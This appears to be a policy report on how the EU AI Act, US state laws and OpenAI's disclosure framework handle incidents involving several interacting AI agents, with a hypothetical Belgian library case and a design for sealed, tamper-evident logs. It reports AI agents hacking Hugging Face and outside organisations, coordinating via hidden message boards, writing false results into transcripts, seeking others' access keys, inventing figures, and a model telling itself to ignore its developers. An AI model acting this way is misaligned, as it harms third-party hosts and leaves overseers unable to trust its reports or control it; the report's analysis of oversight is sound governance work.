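The postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The last duty in the table protects people, so it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to another agent.

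Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in the DseWiki case, because researchers found the posts about three months after agents wrote the first one. But agents were using the web-scanning service urlquery by 6 March, and under the same limit, log entries from then would have expired by early September, just as outsiders began looking.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of incident reports, since an authority that receives many of them can notice a harmful pattern. This could work well when agents from different companies interact, because each company may see only its part of an incident. But Article 73 reports go to the country where the incident happened, so if agents cause trouble in five countries, five authorities could each receive only one report.

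The reporting duty now in force covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission has published a form for them and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

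A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cyberattack. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring delays the report. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only about a week after the attack ended.

The Commission can also evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to a whole model, so withdrawing one used by millions of customers would be a disproportionate way to stop two agents.

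### Stopping one agent among several

The Act's human-oversight duty includes a way for a person to interrupt the system, such as a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a known party responsible for each part, and that these assumptions don't hold when agents act and adapt on their own. They also think occasional checks don't give regulators the tools to intervene.

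These problems get worse when agents work in groups. A stop button may halt an agent without halting the helpers it started, the programs it launched or the agents that read its notes. Undoing the agent's work (rollback) can restore a deleted file but can't erase what other companies' agents have already read.

These are reasons to define more carefully what a stop must cover. OpenAI's Control Room can halt all connected research jobs because one company runs them. To stop a group of agents that spans several companies, each company would have to step in, and the Act does not require them to do so together.

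### Three agents on a library's server

In a hypothetical example, a public library in Belgium lets visitors suggest corrections to its online catalogue. A recruitment firm's agent uses the catalogue to check job applicants' publications, a publisher's agent to list out-of-print books, and a retired teacher's agent to trace her family history. The firm's and the publisher's agents run on a model from developer A, and the teacher's on a model from developer B. Both models are among the most capable.

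The agents start leaving one another search tips on the corrections page. Each agent then sends far more searches than before, and together they take the catalogue offline for two days. Repairs cost €30,000. One of the notes contains an applicant's name and date of birth.

This is roughly where each party stands in December 2026:

| Party | Must record | May read | Must tell | May shut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
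| Recruitment firm | How it uses applicants' data, under data-protection law; no AI Act rule yet | Its own agent's history | The data-protection authority, normally within 72 hours of learning of the leak | Its own agent |
| Publisher | No rule | Its own agent's history | No rule | Its own agent |
| Teacher | No rule | Her own agent's history | No rule | Her own agent |
| Developers A and B | Relevant information about serious incidents | Their own customers' transcripts, within the limits of contracts and privacy law | The AI Office, if the incident is serious | Their own customers' access to the model |
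| Library | No AI Act rule | Its own pages and server records | No AI Act rule; possibly the data-protection authority | Its own pages and visitors' access to them |

The library suffered the damage but has no right under the Act to see any transcript. Its server records might lead it to a cloud company, but the company needn't name the customer without a legal order. The library could close the corrections page, and should do so first, because that ends the contact between the agents without anyone needing to find the operators.

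If Developer A promised the publisher that it would keep no logs, it might have no record of what the publisher's agent did. The AI Office could ask both developers for information and combine their answers, but it would first have to learn of the incident.

The developers have to report only serious incidents. Agent Liability EU, a guide for deployers, summarises the Act's definition as an incident that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A library catalogue is probably not critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether €30,000 counts as serious damage or whether one leaked date of birth counts as a breach of fundamental rights. If developer A decides it must report and developer B decides it needn't, the AI Office will learn about only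 two of the three agents.

The postponed rules would improve oversight of one agent, the recruitment firm's, which would be high-risk from December 2027. Its provider would have to build in logging and a way to interrupt it. The firm would have to keep the logs it controls for six months, have a competent person oversee the agent, and tell the provider if it had reason to think the agent posed a risk. The other two agents would remain outside these rules, although they did the same things on the same page. The firm's log might show its agent reading a tip, but not why the publisher's agent had written it.

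The gaps would be smaller if one company had run all three agents. An orchestration layer, which is software that assigns tasks and passes messages between agents, lets its operator see the whole exchange and stop every agent. Nobody ran such a layer at the library, because the agents met there by chance.

### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses the division of responsibility. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Among them are traceable identity, auditability, continuous checks while an agent runs, interruptibility and human oversight, which correspond to the parts of an oversight system. Another principle, multi-agent stability, matters only when agents interact.

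Bengio and colleagues write that no single party can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. They also acknowledge that practices for groups of agents are among the less mature ones. Their account of shared responsibility matches the library case but gives the library little practical help, because a host needs to know which company must answer its call. When responsibility is shared, each company may wait for another to act. The Consensus is a scientific report with no legal force, so governments or contracts would have to turn its principles into duties for particular parties.

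### US state laws

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state must also accept reports from members of the public, so a host could file one.

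However, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the library's losses would be far less serious. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. One kind of incident involves a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and some of OpenAI's agents did put false results in their transcripts. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, but that exception might not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception. The harder requirement to meet is that the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

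New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for a report, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither state's law gives a host the right to read an agent's transcript or order a developer to stop it.

OpenAI had already described how it would comply in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company detects critical safety incidents, investigates them and reports them to outsiders. It published the framework on 28 May 2026, about two days after one of its teams noticed the hidden message board. A reporting procedure works only if the people who notice a possible incident know that the procedure applies to them.

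### The case against logging everything

The library incident would be easier to investigate if every party kept complete records for years, but those records would also contain much that is unrelated to it. The recruitment firm's transcripts describe job applicants who never agreed to let a library or a rival developer read about them. The teacher's transcripts contain her relatives' names, illnesses and quarrels. The library's server records show what its readers search for, which librarians have good reason to protect.

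Logs can also expose companies' secrets. A transcript can reveal a publisher's plans, and a model's chain of thought can help a competitor train a similar model. A marketplace's logs would show rivals who its customers are and what they pay.

The risk of a leak grows with time. Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each month of getting into a log store. The chance that they get in while a particular log is there is:

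1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of months the company keeps it. After six months the chance is about 6 per cent, and after five years about 45 per cent. Moltbook exposed agents' private messages within days of opening, so a host with poor security can do harm even with a short retention period. European data-protection law already requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

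One compromise is to keep a small part of the logs readable and seal the rest. The readable part might show which agent contacted which server and when, with a code in place of the owner's name. The US record of stock orders already identifies customers by code. The library could use the readable part to find the three agents without learning anything about the teacher's family.

For the sealed part, a gateway outside the agent's control could encrypt each entry as it arrives. The operator, the developer and an independent investigator might each hold a share of the key. Any two shares would open the log, so the developer couldn't read it alone and the operator couldn't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. After the library incident, the investigator could open only the entries about the library from those two days, provided the gateway had encrypted each period separately.

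Sealing a log doesn't by itself prove that nobody has changed it. For that, the gateway can calculate a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a function that turns any text into a short string, called a fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint and every later one change. An outsider who already holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can therefore detect the change, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the entries contain.

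Sealing protects a record only after the gateway makes it, so the gateway would also seal any false results an agent had written into its transcript. Sealing also makes it harder for staff to browse the logs for problems nobody expected. A program could check each entry for known problems before the gateway seals it, and a company could let reviewers open a small random sample.

The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. If the threshold is too low, investigators could read private logs after every minor complaint, and if it is too high, the library would never get an answer. Opening a record of one agent's contact with one server could reasonably require less evidence than opening the agent's whole transcript.

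Investigators can also read material without publishing it. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets they see in their work, which gives developers less reason to withhold transcripts. This arrangement would be stronger than the one after the Hugging Face attack, which let OpenAI remove non-public information from the outside researchers' report.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

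OpenAI did publish the rules for disclosing misalignment that it had promised on 5 September 2026. They appeared on 16 September as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it and choose one of three tracks:

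- a case that is ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will report publicly within six business days;
- a case that needs a minor investigation, which it will report within 12 business days;
- a case that needs a larger investigation, which will take longer.

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. The framework favours disclosure when an incident's importance is uncertain, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the release of details.

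Two of the first six reports concerned contact between agents. In one, agents used the package server as a message board, and in the other, they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. In a third case, OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased Astra model told itself to ignore its developers' messages. In a fourth, a model looked for other people's access keys and then invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.

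The dates suggest OpenAI noticed some of this late. It says it observed the behaviour described in the six reports within the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident.

The deadlines might not have helped with DseWiki. If OpenAI had put the wiki on the 12-day track on Monday 22 June, the day after the first visit from its network, the public report would have been due around 8 or 9 July, just as agents were turning to Hugging Face. But complex cases involving third parties generally go on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline. Incidents on other people's servers are therefore the most likely to be reported late, even though those hosts need to know most urgently. OpenAI could fix this by notifying the affected host within a day or two and publishing the full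 account later.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is true of public disclosure, but the AI Act already required serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office.

### What authorities have done about the 2026 incidents

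The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 7 September a spokesperson for the Commission said it was looking into the takeover of DseWiki and had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) doesn't specify which incident the report covered.

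A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. The lack of a report doesn't by itself establish that OpenAI broke the law, because the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

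In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic's case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape.

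By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December, though the decision might slip into January. That would be about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's powers can punish a developer or change how it prepares, but so far they have been far too slow to stop agents during an incident.

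The Commission may also lack authority over some of what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the companies' tests outside the Act. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release, which supports the lawyers' view. The Act still covers tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside a sandbox.

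The Commission's position is stronger for the remaining agents because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the exemption covers every unreleased model, an attack carried out entirely by such models could fall outside the reporting duty, however much it damaged someone else's server.
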